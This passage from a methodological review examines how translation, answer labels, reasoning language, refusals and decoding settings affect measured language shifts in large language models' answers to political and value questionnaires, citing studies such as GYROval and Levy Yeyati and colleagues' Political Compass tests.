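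A translation can keep an item's basic meaning and still change its feeling. For the Chinese version of "The system sympathized with me", Schmidmaier and colleagues' experts rejected 同情, which often implies pity, and chose 共情, which is closer to empathy, because the scale is about empathy. Back-translators returned "empathy", so the approved Chinese no longer matches the English verb "sympathized". *Leveraging Artificial Intelligence to Linguistically Compare Test Translations* (2026) suggests that such changes are common. It used language-processing software to compare 13 translations of two psychological measures and found that emotional tone and intensity could vary greatly between versions. This matters for value items because a harsher word for "disobey" or "punish" can change how many respondents agree.

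The answer options need as much care as the statements because they affect every item. Mohler and colleagues report on five surveys of self-rated health, in countries including China, Germany and the United States, where inconsistent translations of the option "fair" changed the distribution of answers. Schmidmaier and colleagues translated "strongly agree" and "strongly disagree" as 非常同意 and 非常不同意, literally "very much agree" and "very much disagree". Chinese questionnaires also use 完全同意, "completely agree", which sounds more absolute. A model that chooses "strongly agree" in English may choose only "agree" in Chinese when the top option is 完全同意.

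Their own results show how hard such an effect is to detect. The 200 Chinese and 200 English-language participants each watched a video of one of four systems, two of them designed to show empathy. The two groups gave the empathic systems similar ratings. But the Chinese participants rated the systems designed without empathy much higher than the English-language participants did, with medians up to 52 points apart on a 100-point subscale, even though the scale had passed the usual tests of scalar invariance. Schmidmaier and colleagues suggest that differences in culture, recruitment or the use of extreme answers may explain the gap. They doubt that a general translation fault caused it, because such a fault should have moved all the ratings alike. But a bottom label that sounds stronger in Chinese would mainly affect low ratings, so it remains a possible cause. A researcher can test this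 directly with models by keeping the statements fixed and swapping the labels.

Chinese marks gender differently from French. The words for "he" and "she" sound the same but are written differently (他 and 她), and a model reads the written form. Mohler and colleagues give Chinese as a language that does not distinguish the two, which is true only of speech. Using 他 for an unknown person, as Chinese writers often do, makes the portrait slightly male. Repeating 这个人 ("this person") avoids choosing a gender.

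References to the respondent's country can change meaning in translation. The everyday Chinese word for "country", 国家, also means "the state", so an item about loyalty to one's country can read as one about loyalty to the state. In mainland writing, 我国 ("our country") conventionally means China, so the natural Chinese translation of an English item about "our country" may be about China even though the original names no particular place. Naming a country in both languages would make both versions refer to the same place, but it could act as the kind of persona that the main condition should avoid. General wording, such as "people should support their own country", is safer if the original allows it.

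Political slogans can have different associations in translation. One Political Compass statement calls "from each according to his ability, to each according to his need" a fundamentally good idea. Chinese has a fixed version of this slogan, 各尽所能,按需分配, known from official accounts of communism. Using it keeps the reference to Marx but adds associations that the English may not have for an American reader, while a fresh translation loses the reference. Neither choice is simply wrong, and a model might answer the two versions quite differently. Testing both on the same model would show how much the wording affects its answers.

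### A test on five models

Levy Yeyati and colleagues directly tested whether the official translations cause a model's language shift. They gave the Political Compass to GPT-3.5, GPT-4o, GPT-5.2, Qwen-2.5 and Mistral Large in English, Spanish and French. They sent each of the 62 statements as a separate request, and each model completed the questionnaire four times per language at a temperature of 0.5. Of 3,720 planned answers, 3,711 were usable.

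To calculate a shift, they compared a model's answers to the same items in two languages:

shift = (sum over items of [average points in Spanish − average points in English]) / c

The points are the fixed weights the test gives each answer. The constant c, which is 8 for the economic axis and 19.5 for the social axis, puts the result on the test's usual scale. A positive shift means a move to the right on the economic axis or towards authoritarianism on the social axis.

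Levy Yeyati and colleagues also checked whether a few statements were responsible for each shift. They redrew the set of statements at random 10,000 times, repeating some and leaving out others, and recalculated the shift each time. A shift counts as robust here if the middle 90% of the results lie on the same side of zero. This test doesn't show that the shift would hold for other political questions, because the Political Compass is a fixed set of statements and not a random sample of political questions.

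With the official translations, 13 of the 30 shifts were robust. Five of them were in GPT-3.5, the oldest model. In French it was 4.781 points further right and 4.179 points more authoritarian than in English. Most of the other large shifts went the opposite way. GPT-4o was 2.410 points more libertarian in French, and Mistral Large was 1.719 points further left in Spanish. Qwen-2.5 had no robust shifts. Despite these shifts, every model stayed on the economic left in all three languages.

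These moves changed the order of the models. Of the ten possible pairs among the five models, four or five reversed between English and each other language, depending on the axis. Some of these reversals mean little. GPT-4o and Mistral Large were only 0.064 points apart on the English social axis, so another four runs might have swapped them. The four economic reversals in Spanish are more substantial. They all occurred because Mistral Large went from the furthest right of the five models in English to the furthest left in Spanish.

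To test whether mistranslation caused the shift, Levy Yeyati and colleagues audited the official Spanish version for changes in meaning. They did this before looking at any answers, which kept knowledge of the items that had moved the models most from biasing the search. They flagged 10 of the 62 items. Those items contributed 17% of the total movement on the economic axis and 22% on the social axis, not much more than their 16% share of the questionnaire. Removing them did not reverse the direction of any robust shift between English and Spanish. However, an audit can miss changes, and differences in tone are easy to overlook.

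They then used DeepL, a machine translation system, to make new Spanish and French translations from the English. In Spanish, 55 of the 62 items differed from the official text. Twelve of the 13 robust shifts kept their direction and stayed robust. The exception was Mistral Large's leftward shift in Spanish, which shrank from 1.719 to 1.188 points and depended on which items were included. Six other shifts became robust only with the new translations.

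Levy Yeyati and colleagues report correlations of 0.94 or higher between the shifts from the two sets of translations. With only five models, one outlier can account for most of a correlation that high. Without GPT-3.5, the correlation for the economic shift between English and Spanish falls from 0.94 to about 0.79. The official translations clearly don't explain the whole shift, but the two sets agree less closely for newer models than the reported correlations suggest.

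### Rewording the questionnaire and replacing it

In a further test, Levy Yeyati and colleagues changed the wording within each language by using DeepL to translate every version, including the English, into German and back. This reworded 53 English items, 57 Spanish and 59 French. The table shows the economic shifts under all three sets of wording, with robust shifts in bold.

| Model | Comparison | Official | DeepL translation | Reworded |
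|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | Spanish − English | **+2.125** | **+2.656** | −0.031 |
| GPT-4o | Spanish − English | −0.062 | −0.625 | **−1.906** |
| GPT-5.2 | Spanish − English | −0.094 | +0.250 | **−1.031** |
| Qwen-2.5 | Spanish − English | 0.000 | +0.594 | **−1.469** |
| Mistral Large | Spanish − English | **−1.719** | −1.188 | **−1.562** |
| GPT-3.5 | French − English | **+4.781** | **+5.625** | **+2.594** |
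| GPT-4o | French − English | −0.938 | **−1.917** | −2.031 |
| GPT-5.2 | French − English | **−1.719** | **−1.625** | **−3.062** |
| Qwen-2.5 | French − English | +0.312 | −0.469 | −0.500 |
| Mistral Large | French − English | −1.312 | **−1.750** | −1.531 |

Rewording removed GPT-3.5's large Spanish shift and introduced one in Qwen-2.5. Qwen-2.5 appeared stable across languages on the official versions but moved left in Spanish on the reworded ones, so testing only one set would have missed that its shift depends on wording.

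The English text may explain much of this. For four of the five models, the reworded English moved the economic score 0.906 to 2.469 points to the right. A higher English score lowers the Spanish shift even if the Spanish answers stay the same. The French shifts also fell for all five models, as one would expect if the English scores had moved. Levy Yeyati and colleagues caution that they collected the original and reworded answers in separate sessions, so wording may not be the only cause. Even so, the English wording can also introduce error, and a study that rewords only the translations would miss it.

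Rewording can also change the gap between two models' shifts, so comparing model families does not always cancel out the effect of wording. With the official wording, Qwen-2.5 and Mistral Large differed by 1.719 points in how far their economic scores moved between English and Spanish. The difference was similar with DeepL's translation (1.782) but fell to 0.093 with the reworded questionnaires. GPT-5.2 and Qwen-2.5, by contrast, never differed by more than half a point in their Spanish shifts.

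Rewording the statements by machine translation to German and back may have altered some of their meanings, which could account for part of the change. The overall correlations between original and reworded answers were high, from 0.920 in English to 0.944 in French, but this is limited reassurance because a correlation can stay high while many answers move slightly in the same direction. Qwen-2.5's answers to the two English versions correlated at 0.954, yet its Spanish shift still changed by almost a point and a half.

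Levy Yeyati and colleagues also replaced the Political Compass with another questionnaire, the IDRlabs Political Coordinates Test. Models' scores again differed by language, but the pattern changed. GPT-5.2, Qwen-2.5 and Mistral Large scored further left on economics in Spanish than in English, while GPT-3.5 no longer shifted right. Only Mistral Large had a robust leftward shift in Spanish on both official tests. Assigning the models Argentine political identities also changed the pattern. Qwen-2.5 then shifted robustly between English and Spanish under two of the five identities, and Mistral Large no longer had any robust shifts.

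Other questionnaires may show almost no language effect. Levy Yeyati and colleagues cite a study by Weeber and colleagues that put 239 statements from voting advice websites to six models in five Western European languages and found very few significant differences. Those statements concern specific policies, whereas many Political Compass items are broad and provocative, so their wording may matter more. The two studies also used different models, which could explain some of the difference.

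### What agreement between versions shows

The DeepL test rules out the explanation that the shifts come only from faults peculiar to the official Spanish and French translations, but it does not show that language alone causes them. The official and DeepL translations start from the same English sentences, so an ambiguity in the English can affect both. Translators can also make the same natural choice, as two Chinese translators might by both using 上帝. Retranslating only the statements also leaves any fault in the answer options in place.

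The study has no Chinese version, so it did not test Qwen-2.5, its only Chinese model, in Chinese. This limits its use for comparing American and Chinese models. English, Spanish and French share much political vocabulary, so two competent Spanish translations of a statement about markets or religion may differ less than two Chinese ones. The wording effect could therefore be larger in Chinese.

If two translations produce the same shift, the cause is probably something they share. The more independent the translations are, the fewer possible causes remain. Two machine translations of one English text narrow the search only a little. An official translation and one by a separate team narrow it more, especially if the team also uses its own answer labels. Some faults lie in the concept an item measures, and finding them may require items written first in Chinese.

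When versions in the same language give different results, wording matters at least as much as language, and the researcher should not report either result as the effect of language. To check for this, the researcher can reword the items within every language, including English, and measure how far each model's score moves. A language shift is credible if it has the same direction in every version and is clearly larger than those movements. In French, GPT-3.5 moves to the right in every version, and GPT-4o moves towards the libertarian side in every version, by −2.410, −2.000 and −2.423 points. Qwen-2.5's Spanish shift on economics fails the test because it is zero in one version, positive in another and negative in the third.

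A gap between two families' shifts should also hold in every version. If it doesn't, the researcher can compare the answers item by item and ask bilingual readers what changed in the items where the answers diverge. A clear mistranslation is a reason to correct the item and run it again. If both wordings are reasonable, the published result should give the scores for each.

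## Administer the items and account for refusals

A difference between a model's answers in two languages may hold across several translations and still come from how the researcher administers the items. The same setting may affect the model's answers more in one language than in the other. The model may also refuse more items in one language, so that its average scores for the two languages cover different questions.

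### The language of the prompt and of the reasoning

The parts of a prompt need not all be in the same language. In the Chinese condition of their study, Haslett and colleagues translated the whole prompt into Chinese, including the instruction to respond only with a number. Chinese users would normally write to a model this way, but a change in score could then come from the instruction as well as from the statements. Translating only one at a time would separate their effects.

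The language of the question can also affect whether a model answers. *Investigating the Influence of Prompt and Response Languages on LLM Content Generation* (2026) varied the prompt language and the required reply language independently, using English and Norwegian. When the prompt was in Norwegian, GPT-4o, DeepSeek and Phi-4 declined to discuss whether it is ethical to genetically modify humans, even if the reply had to be in English. This is only one question, but a study that always matched the two languages could not have determined which of them caused the refusals.

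Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and the language of that reasoning can matter more than the language of the item. Li, Kang and De Bie (2026), in *Untangling Input Language from Reasoning Language*, tested this with moral dilemmas in English and Chinese. They told nine models to reason in one language or the other. Four were Chinese (Qwen3-235B, DeepSeek-R1-0528, GLM-4.6 and Ernie-4.5-21B) and five were Western (Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-OSS-20B, Grok-4, Nemotron-Nano-9B and Magistral-Medium-2506). On 847 dilemmas from a Reddit forum, changing the reasoning language moved the share of verdicts against the narrator by an average of 7.2 percentage points, compared with 3.5 points for changing the language of the dilemma. The figures for 1,048 dilemmas of Chinese origin were almost the same.

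For most models, however, changing the language of the dilemma reversed about as many individual verdicts as changing the language of the reasoning. This suggests that the reasoning language shifts verdicts mainly in one direction, while the dilemma language shifts them in both directions and the changes partly cancel. A study that reports only average scores would miss much of the effect of the dilemma language.

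The instruction to reason in Chinese also gave the model a kind of persona by telling it that it was a native Chinese speaker. Models did not always follow the language instructions. Gemini-2.5-Flash and o4-mini never reasoned in Chinese when told to. When models were given a dilemma in Chinese and told to reason in English, compliance ranged from 0% to 97% and was lowest among the Chinese models. A researcher who gives two models the same Chinese questionnaire may therefore be comparing one that reasons in Chinese with one that reasons in English. Checking the written reasoning, where the developer makes it visible, would reveal this.

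### Labels, order and scale direction

Some models favour an answer because of its label or its place in the list. Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, put questions from a United States census survey to 43 models and found that the order and labels of the options largely determined the answers. Once they randomised the order, the answers were close to random. Those models are now old, but *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026) also found order effects. It reversed the answer scale for half of the responses, and average answers shifted towards the later options by about 0.20 on a 0–1 scale. This equals 0.8 points on a 1–5 scale, which is larger than many of the gaps between models.

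The usual remedy is to reverse the scale in half the runs, convert those answers back and average the two halves. *Social Bias or Social Desirability?* (2026) keeps the numbers in place and reverses their labels, so a 5 means "strongly agree" in one run and "strongly disagree" in the next. Averaging removes the preference only if it is equally strong in both directions of the scale.

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, found that a model's preference for an answer position can differ greatly between languages, so it may not cancel out of the language shift. They gave models multiple-choice knowledge questions and moved the correct answer from A to B, C and D. GPT-5.2's accuracy varied by 3.6 percentage points between the best and worst positions in English, and by 20.8 in Chinese. The gap for DeepSeek-V3.2 was 3.4 points in English and 7.6 in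 Chinese, and for DeepSeek-V4 it was only 1.5 and 2.2.

These items do not measure values, and the models answered them with extended reasoning turned off. Turning it on nearly removed the problem in DeepSeek-V3.2. But value items may be more vulnerable, because they have no correct answer to outweigh the preference. A questionnaire with a fixed option order could then produce a larger shift between languages in GPT-5.2 than in DeepSeek-V3.2 even if neither model's values changed, and this difference would look like an interaction between model family and language.

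### Repeats, temperature and step-by-step answers

Reversing the options is usually a better use of money than repeating the same prompt many more times. *GYROval* put each of its 225 scenarios to most models 30 times at temperature zero, for 6,750 answers per model. Answers to the same scenario were so alike that all 6,750 held about as much information as 227 independent answers. But the benchmark kept its two options in a fixed order, and the option that counted towards secular or emancipative values came second in 129 of the 141 scenarios where a program could identify it. A model that favoured the second option would have scored as more secular and emancipative. A pilot found no substantial order effect, but its records omit the sample size and effect sizes.

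Raising the temperature from zero to the developer's recommended setting made no significant difference to any of the eleven models that *GYROval* tested this way. The setting matters more when a model's probability is split almost evenly between answers. Suppose a model gives a 4 with probability 55% and a 2 with probability 45% in English, and the reverse in Chinese. Greedy decoding (temperature zero) gives a 4 in English and a 2 in Chinese, a shift of two points. Random sampling gives averages of 3.1 and 2.9, a shift of 0.2.

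Libovický measured the effect of these choices by giving 143 World Values Survey questions to four small models in English, German and Czech. Each model either gave a number directly or wrote a step-by-step justification first. The table shows the average squared difference between the English answers and Americans' average answers, on a 0–1 scale.

| Model | Direct, greedy | Direct, sampled | Step by step, greedy | Step by step, sampled |
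|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 0.098 | 0.073 | 0.088 | 0.059 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct v0.1 | 0.094 | 0.041 | 0.188 | 0.022 |
| EuroLLM 9B Instruct | 0.165 | 0.059 | 0.130 | 0.125 |
| Qwen2.5 7B Instruct | 0.082 | 0.074 | 0.199 | 0.062 |

Sampling brought the answers closer to the American averages in all eight comparisons. Libovický recommends combining it with step-by-step answers and drawing at least 100 samples. That advice suits three of the models, but step-by-step answers roughly doubled EuroLLM's distance from the American averages under sampling.

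The decoding method also changed the apparent effect of language. With step-by-step answers and greedy decoding, EuroLLM's distance from the American averages was 0.130 in English and 0.358 in Czech. With sampling, it was 0.125 and 0.120. Qwen2.5's distance fell from 0.199 in English to 0.116 in Czech with greedy decoding, and from 0.062 to 0.048 with sampling. A researcher who used only greedy decoding would have concluded that Czech moved EuroLLM much further from the American averages and Qwen2.5 closer to them. With sampling, both effects nearly disappear, although two sets of answers can be equally far from the American averages and still differ from each other. The study did not test Chinese, and larger models may be less sensitive to decoding.

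Libovický put the whole questionnaire into one conversation to study how the answers relate to one another. In such a conversation, a model has access to its earlier answers and may keep later ones consistent with them. Answers to late items may also be missing. *Delving Into the Psychology of Machines* (2025) gives memory and output limits as the most plausible reason for gaps in questionnaires that models fill in. If a questionnaire takes up more tokens in one language, such a limit could cut off more items in that language. Sending each item separately avoids both problems but takes more requests.

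### Which models decline, and in which language

Most of the choices above change the answers a model gives. When a model doesn't answer some items, its average covers only the items that remain. This is the main risk when administering the items, because the remaining answers can look normal.

Shao and colleagues treated non-answers as results. Their seven instruments covered the Big Five personality traits, moral foundations, Jungian thinking styles, utilitarian judgement, moral disengagement, social dominance and sadistic impulses. Nine models completed them five times in each language. The prompt told each model to answer as itself and to write "N/A" if an item had no stable equivalent for an AI. A separate setting capped each reply at 32 tokens.

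The program sent each item until it got a valid answer, up to five times. The published non-answer rates therefore count only items that failed all five times. If attempts are independent, an item that a model declines half the time has a 3% chance of being counted as a non-answer, and one that it declines 90% of the time has a 59% chance. Some of the recorded scores may come from items that the model declined several times before answering.

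| Model | Non-answers, both languages |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 37.81% |
| Doubao-Seed-1.8 | 21.03% |
| Kimi-K2 | 20.26% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 16.84% |
| GPT-5.4 | 10.90% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 4.65% |
| Claude-Haiku-4.5 and Claude-Sonnet-4.5 | about 3% each |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite | 1.94% |

Overall, the models failed to answer 17.16% of items in English and 9.48% in Chinese, and every model had more non-answers in English. DeepSeek-V3.2 failed to answer 44.90% of items in English and 30.71% in Chinese, while Kimi-K2 failed to answer 34.06% in English but only 6.45% in Chinese.

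The three models from China-based providers had an average refusal rate of 26.37%, compared with 6.80% for the six others. Content rules for models released in China might explain refusals of political questions, but these instruments deal mostly with personality and morality, and the rates were higher in English. Developer origin is also a poor guide to individual models. Gemini-2.5-Flash was much closer to Kimi-K2 than to Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite, from the same family.

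Non-answer rates varied with the content of the items, so the missing answers are clearly not a random sample of all answers. The rates reached 35.56% for extraversion on the Jungian instrument, 27.44% for emotional stability, 26.67% for loyalty and 21.67% for purity, but stayed below 3.4% for dominance, moral disengagement and sadistic impulses. A classifier given only which items had gone unanswered identified the right model in 67% to 78% of runs, far above chance.

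Shao and colleagues cannot say why each item went unanswered because they grouped together refusals, statements that an item does not apply to an AI, and replies that the program could not read. A model that began with an explanation could have run out of its 32 tokens before giving a number. A longer limit and a separate code for each kind of failure would help tell these cases apart.

Non-answers also make the score shifts harder to interpret. Models tended to score higher in Chinese than in English on purity, loyalty, authority, dominance and Big Five extraversion. They tended to score lower on fairness, agreeableness, emotional stability, openness, thinking (as opposed to feeling), moral disengagement and instrumental harm (the willingness to hurt some people for a greater good). The higher purity, loyalty and authority scores could suggest that Chinese brings out more traditional values,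 but the purity and loyalty scores could also reflect which items the models skipped. Those two dimensions are among the ones with the most non-answers, and each dimension score averages only the items the model answered.

Refusals can create a shift between languages even when a model's answers stay the same. Suppose a model would give three loyalty items a 4 and three others a 2 in both languages if it answered all six, for an average of 3. If it declines two of the low-scoring items in Chinese, its Chinese average rises to 3.5, and the published result would be a half-point shift towards loyalty.

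Shao and colleagues' item-by-item comparison avoids this problem because it uses a pair of scores only when the model answered the item in both languages. However, they warn that it is not a conventional DIF test. A loyalty item might score higher in Chinese because of its translation or because the model expresses more loyalty in Chinese on every item.

### Prompts that reduce refusals

A researcher can also try to prevent non-answers by changing the prompt. *AIPsychoBench* (Xie, Ma et al., 2025) gave 777 questions from 21 psychological scales to GPT-4, GPT-4o-2024-11-20, GLM-4-plus, Gemini-2.0-flash-exp, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude-3.5-Sonnet-20240620. With the original scales, the models gave valid answers 70.12% of the time. A short prompt telling them to play a person taking a psychological test and answer from their real feelings raised this to 90.40%.

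The original scales produced a different ranking from the one Shao and colleagues found. DeepSeek-R1 answered 84.59% of the questions and GLM-4-plus 78.71%, while GPT-4 answered 56.52% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 49.94%. The two Chinese models declined fewer questions than most of the American ones. The two studies used different model versions, prompts and questions, so a high refusal rate is not a fixed trait of Chinese models.

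The role-playing prompt changed the scores somewhat. Averaged over the 112 subscales, the upward changes came to 3.3% of the maximum score, or about 0.17 points on a scale with a maximum of 5, and the downward changes came to 2.1%. Xie and colleagues consider this acceptable, and a jailbreak prompt they also tried had roughly three times the effect. But they could measure the change only on items that the models had answered both with and without the role-playing prompt. The items that matter most are those that a model answered only when playing a role, and these have no earlier score for comparison.

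Xie and colleagues also gave the scales in seven other languages. In 43 of the 112 subscales, scores differed from the English ones by 5% to 20.2% of the maximum score. The largest difference was in Arabic, where models scored 20.2% higher on a subscale about basing one's self-worth on God's love. In Chinese, scores on an emotional dimension of perfectionism were 9.0% higher. These comparisons used only items with valid answers in both languages, which prevents the kind of false shift shown in the loyalty example. But Xie and colleagues report valid-answer rates by model and by prompt, not by language, so readers cannot tell how many items each comparison left out.

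A blunter method is to remove the "don't know" or refusal option from the list, which the software package described in *QSTN* (2025) can do automatically. This assumes that a forced answer expresses the same disposition as one given when the model could decline. If the model instead picks a number almost at random, the result is effectively a non-answer that looks like a real answer in the data. Running the items with and without the option would show which scores depend on it.

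### How to handle the remaining gaps

Every study should report the non-answer rate for each model in each language. Reporting these rates requires no assumptions about the missing answers, but it does not correct any scores. A single overall rate is not enough. In *GYROval*, only 1.79% of the English responses were unusable, but YandexGPT, YandexGPT-Lite and Alice AI LLM each had 11 scenarios with no usable answers.

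The next step is to compare scores only on items that the model answered in both languages. In the loyalty example, this leaves four items with the same average in each language, and the false shift disappears. Comparing two models requires items that both answered in both languages, which may be a much smaller set. For DeepSeek-V3.2 in English, at least 45% of the answers would drop out.

The remaining items support a conclusion about the whole questionnaire only if the missing ones would have shifted in the same way. That is often doubtful, because models tend to decline the more contentious questions. *People Are Not Just Their Countries* left out every question that at least one model refused completely. One of these asked respondents where they stood between left and right, and another asked how often women exaggerate claims of sexual harassment. Leaving out such questions may produce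 a milder questionnaire on which models agree more.

Researchers can also fill the gaps with estimates. *GYROval* replaced each unusable response with the model's most common answer to the same scenario, which changed its measure of agreement between model rankings by no more than 0.0051. This method assumes that the model would have answered on the failed tries as it did on the others. The assumption had little effect there because *GYROval* replaced only about 1% of the English responses. Researchers cannot use this method for an item that a model never answers.

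Bounds avoid guessing. They show the lowest and highest averages that the complete set of answers could have had. If m is the share of answers missing, then:

lowest average = (1 − m) × observed average + m × lowest option

highest average = (1 − m) × observed average + m × highest option

Suppose 45% of a model's answers are missing, close to DeepSeek-V3.2's rate in English, and the rest average 3.5 on a scale from 1 to 5. The observed answers contribute 0.55 × 3.5 = 1.925 to the full average, which would be 1.925 + 0.45 = 2.375 if every missing answer were a 1 and 1.925 + 2.25 = 4.175 if every missing answer were a 5. The true average could lie anywhere between these figures, and running the same items more often would not narrow the range.

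Now suppose the same model averages 3.8 in Chinese with 31% of its answers missing, which is about DeepSeek-V3.2's rate in that language. Its Chinese average could be anywhere from 2.93 to 4.17. The observed shift is 0.3 points upward, but the true shift could be anything from 1.24 points down to 1.80 points up.

These bounds assume only that each missing item has some answer on the scale that would express the model's value. If an item does not apply to an AI, no such answer exists, and researchers should drop the item for every model. A researcher can narrow the range by assuming more. For example, if the missing English answers would average between 2 and 4, the full average lies between 2.825 and 3.725, but readers then have to accept that assumption.

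When few answers are missing, the bounds are narrow enough to be useful on their own. If 3% of answers are missing in each language, about the rate for the two Claude models, and the averages are near 3.5, any observed shift larger than about 0.12 points would keep its direction whatever the missing answers were.

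## Estimate the language shift and compare it across families

The language shift on an item is the difference between a model's answers to that item in two languages. It is harder to decide how to average these differences and how much independent evidence they contain. The same answers can make a model look stable or strongly affected by language, depending on these decisions.

### Three estimators

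The starting point is the matched difference for one model on one item:

item shift = average answer in language B − average answer in language A

The average of a model's item shifts is its net shift. A family's shift is the average of its models' net shifts, and the family-by-language interaction is the difference between two families:

interaction = average shift of family 1 − average shift of family 2

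In the averages that Negru and colleagues published for their debate statements, the size and direction of the interaction depend on which models are compared. Switching from English to Chinese raised the long-term orientation score by 0.46 for GPT-4.1, 0.09 for Llama-3-70B and 0.55 for Qwen2.5-72B, but lowered it by 0.09 for DeepSeek-R1-0528. Comparing only GPT-4.1 with Qwen gives an interaction of 0.09 points, with the Chinese model shifting slightly further. Comparing GPT-4.1 with DeepSeek gives 0.55 points in the opposite direction. Averaging the two models from each country leaves a gap of less than 0.05 points.

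An interaction should be tested directly, by subtracting one model's language shift from the other's on every item and checking whether the average difference is distinguishable from zero. Researchers sometimes test each model separately instead, and conclude that two models differ because only one has a significant shift. That conclusion does not follow, because a shift of 0.05 can be just significant and one of 0.04 just short of it, even though the two are almost equal.

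The third estimator, rank agreement, orders the models by score in each language and correlates the two orders. Spearman's rank correlation is 1 if the order is the same and −1 if it is reversed. A shift that all models share doesn't affect it, so if every model scored ten points higher in Chinese, the correlation would still be 1. It also depends on how far apart the models are, because a small shift can reorder models with similar scores, as it did for some pairs in the Political Compass study. Rank agreement is therefore useful for deciding whether a ranking in one language holds in another, but it is a poor measure of how much any model's answers change.

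### Net and gross movement

Suppose a model's answers to four items move by +0.3, −0.3, +0.1 and −0.1 when the language changes. The net shift is 0, but the gross shift, which averages the sizes of the movements regardless of direction, is 0.2. Readers who saw only the net shift would conclude that language had no effect on the model, though all four answers changed.

Net shift is the right measure for a claim about a trait, provided that a higher score means more of the same value on every item. Gross shift is more relevant to someone who wants to know whether a model's answer to a single question depends on the language. A large gross shift with a small net shift suggests causes specific to single items, such as translation problems that move scores in different directions. A large net shift suggests a cause that affects many items in the same way, which could be a value or a tendency in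 how the model uses the answer scale.

The Swiss referendum questions in *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* show the difference in a current model. DeepSeek V3.2 voted yes on 54% of the questions in German, 60% in French, 56% in Italian and 58% in Romansh, so its net shift between any two languages was at most six percentage points. But it gave the same answer in all four languages on only 81.2% of the questions. Most of the changes on the remaining questions cancelled out. The reversed verdicts in the study by Li and colleagues also partly cancelled out.

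Random variation can only increase gross shift. Suppose a model is evenly split on an item in both languages and answers it 40 times in each. The two means will still differ by an average of about 0.09 on a 0–1 scale, even though the language has no effect. A researcher can measure this noise by splitting the runs from one language in half and calculating the gross shift between the halves.

### What counts as one observation

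A study with 112 items and 30 answers to each has 3,360 answers per language, but it does not have 3,360 independent pieces of evidence. The survey statistician Leslie Kish's design effect gives the size of the difference:

design effect = 1 + (n − 1) × r

Here n is the number of answers per item and r is how alike those answers are, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. In *GYROval*, r is typically 0.985, so 30 answers per item give a design effect of about 29.6. The 3,360 answers are therefore equivalent to about 114 independent ones, which is close to the number of items. Treating every answer as independent would make the standard error more than five times too small.

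The item is the right unit because the claim is usually about a value that many other items could have measured. Asking the same question again shows more precisely how the model answers that question, but not how it would answer a different one. Repeated answers are enough only when the claim concerns the exact items tested. *Investigating the Influence of Prompt and Response Languages on LLM Content Generation* makes a similar point about the length of models' replies, noting that an analysis that ignored differences between questions would have overstated the significance of the language effects.

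The same formula applies to models from one developer, which often share pretraining text, post-training data and methods. If the shifts of four such models correlate at 0.5, the design effect is 2.5 and the four models provide about as much evidence as 1.6 independent ones. In *GYROval*, two models from the Russian company Yandex, Alice AI LLM and YandexGPT, gave identical English answers on all 214 scenarios for which they had usable answers, so they are effectively one model.

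Models from different regions can also share a lineage. Two Russian models in *GYROval*, T-Lite and A-vibe, have the same number of layers and the same internal width as the Chinese model Qwen3-8B, which suggests that they may have been built from it. Classifying them only as Russian could hide a Chinese base model.

One check is to repeat the analysis with a single model from each developer. In *When Counterbalancing Hides the Bias*, Won, Jang and Kim (2026) did this for a correlation across nine models, four of them from Anthropic, and the correlation barely changed. Another check is to resample whole groups of related answers instead of single answers. *Which Institutional Frameworks Do Chatbots Assume?* (2026) calculates its margins of error by resampling combinations of model and prompt, keeping all the responses for each combination together.

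Even models from unrelated developers are not fully independent if they all answer the same translated items. One mistranslation can shift every model's answers in the same direction, and adding more models will not remove the error.

### Eleven models in English and Russian

*GYROval* reports a language shift in unusual detail. Each scenario offers two legitimate courses of action. Half the scenarios contrast sacred with secular values, and half contrast obedience with emancipative values such as autonomy, equality and having a voice. A model's score on each axis is the share of its answers that favour the secular or emancipative option, from 0 to 1. Twenty models answered in English, and eleven of them also answered a Russian translation: Claude Sonnet 4.5, DeepSeek-V3.2, Qwen3-Max and eight Russian models.

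In Russian, ten of the eleven models gave more emancipative answers and seven gave more secular ones. Ignoring direction, the average net shift per model was 0.029 on the emancipative axis and 0.036 on the secular one. Each axis has 112 distinct scenarios, and the models nearly always gave the same answer when asked again, so these shifts equal a net change of three or four scenarios per model on each axis. DeepSeek-V3.2 shifted the most, moving 0.071 towards secular values, or about eight scenarios.

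Whether these shifts count as significant depends on the unit of analysis. There were 22 comparisons, one for each model on each axis:

| Unit of analysis | Significant at the 5% level | Significant after correcting for 22 tests |
|---|---|---|
| Single answers | 12 | 11 |
| Scenarios | 2 | 0 |

With scenarios as the unit of analysis, only Qwen3-Max's shift on the secular axis (p = 0.007) and GigaChat-2-Max's shift on the emancipative axis (p = 0.043) were significant at the 0.05 level. Chance alone would produce about one significant result in 22 tests.

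This does not rule out a language effect. Splitting the runs within one language gave differences of at most 0.0013, so the models clearly answered these particular scenarios differently in Russian. It is uncertain whether other scenarios would show the same shift. *GYROval* cites a calculation that detecting a difference of 0.03 with 80% probability typically takes about 1,000 items, roughly nine times as many as each axis has.

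The agreement among ten of the eleven models is weaker evidence than it looks, because the eleven include near-duplicates and all answered the same translation. If the models were independent, a split this lopsided would arise by chance only about 1% of the time. Three Russian items have only 31%, 45% and 54% as many words as the English originals, compared with an average of 89%, so they may have lost some of their content. If all three were on one axis and reversed a model's answer in the same direction, they would shift its score by 0.027, almost as much as the average shift.

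The fixed option order is another possible cause. The secular or emancipative option usually comes second, so a stronger preference for the second option in Russian would raise the scores on both axes without any change in values.

Switching from English to Russian reordered the models a little, mostly among those with similar scores. The rank correlation between the two languages was 0.90 on the emancipative axis and 0.79 on the secular one, compared with 1.00 between halves of the runs in one language. In English, the twenty models' overall scores ranged from 0.551 to 0.839, so a typical language shift was about a tenth of that range.

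*GYROval* found no link between the size of the shift and where the developer is based. Two Yandex models shifted by no more than 0.02 on either axis, while DeepSeek-V3.2, Qwen3-Max and two Russian GigaChat models shifted the most. This is good evidence that Russian models do not all react to Russian in the same way. It is much weaker evidence about American and Chinese models, because the bilingual group had one American model and two Chinese ones. Both Chinese models were among the four that shifted most, but that would happen by chance about one time in nine.

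### Four studies with other measures

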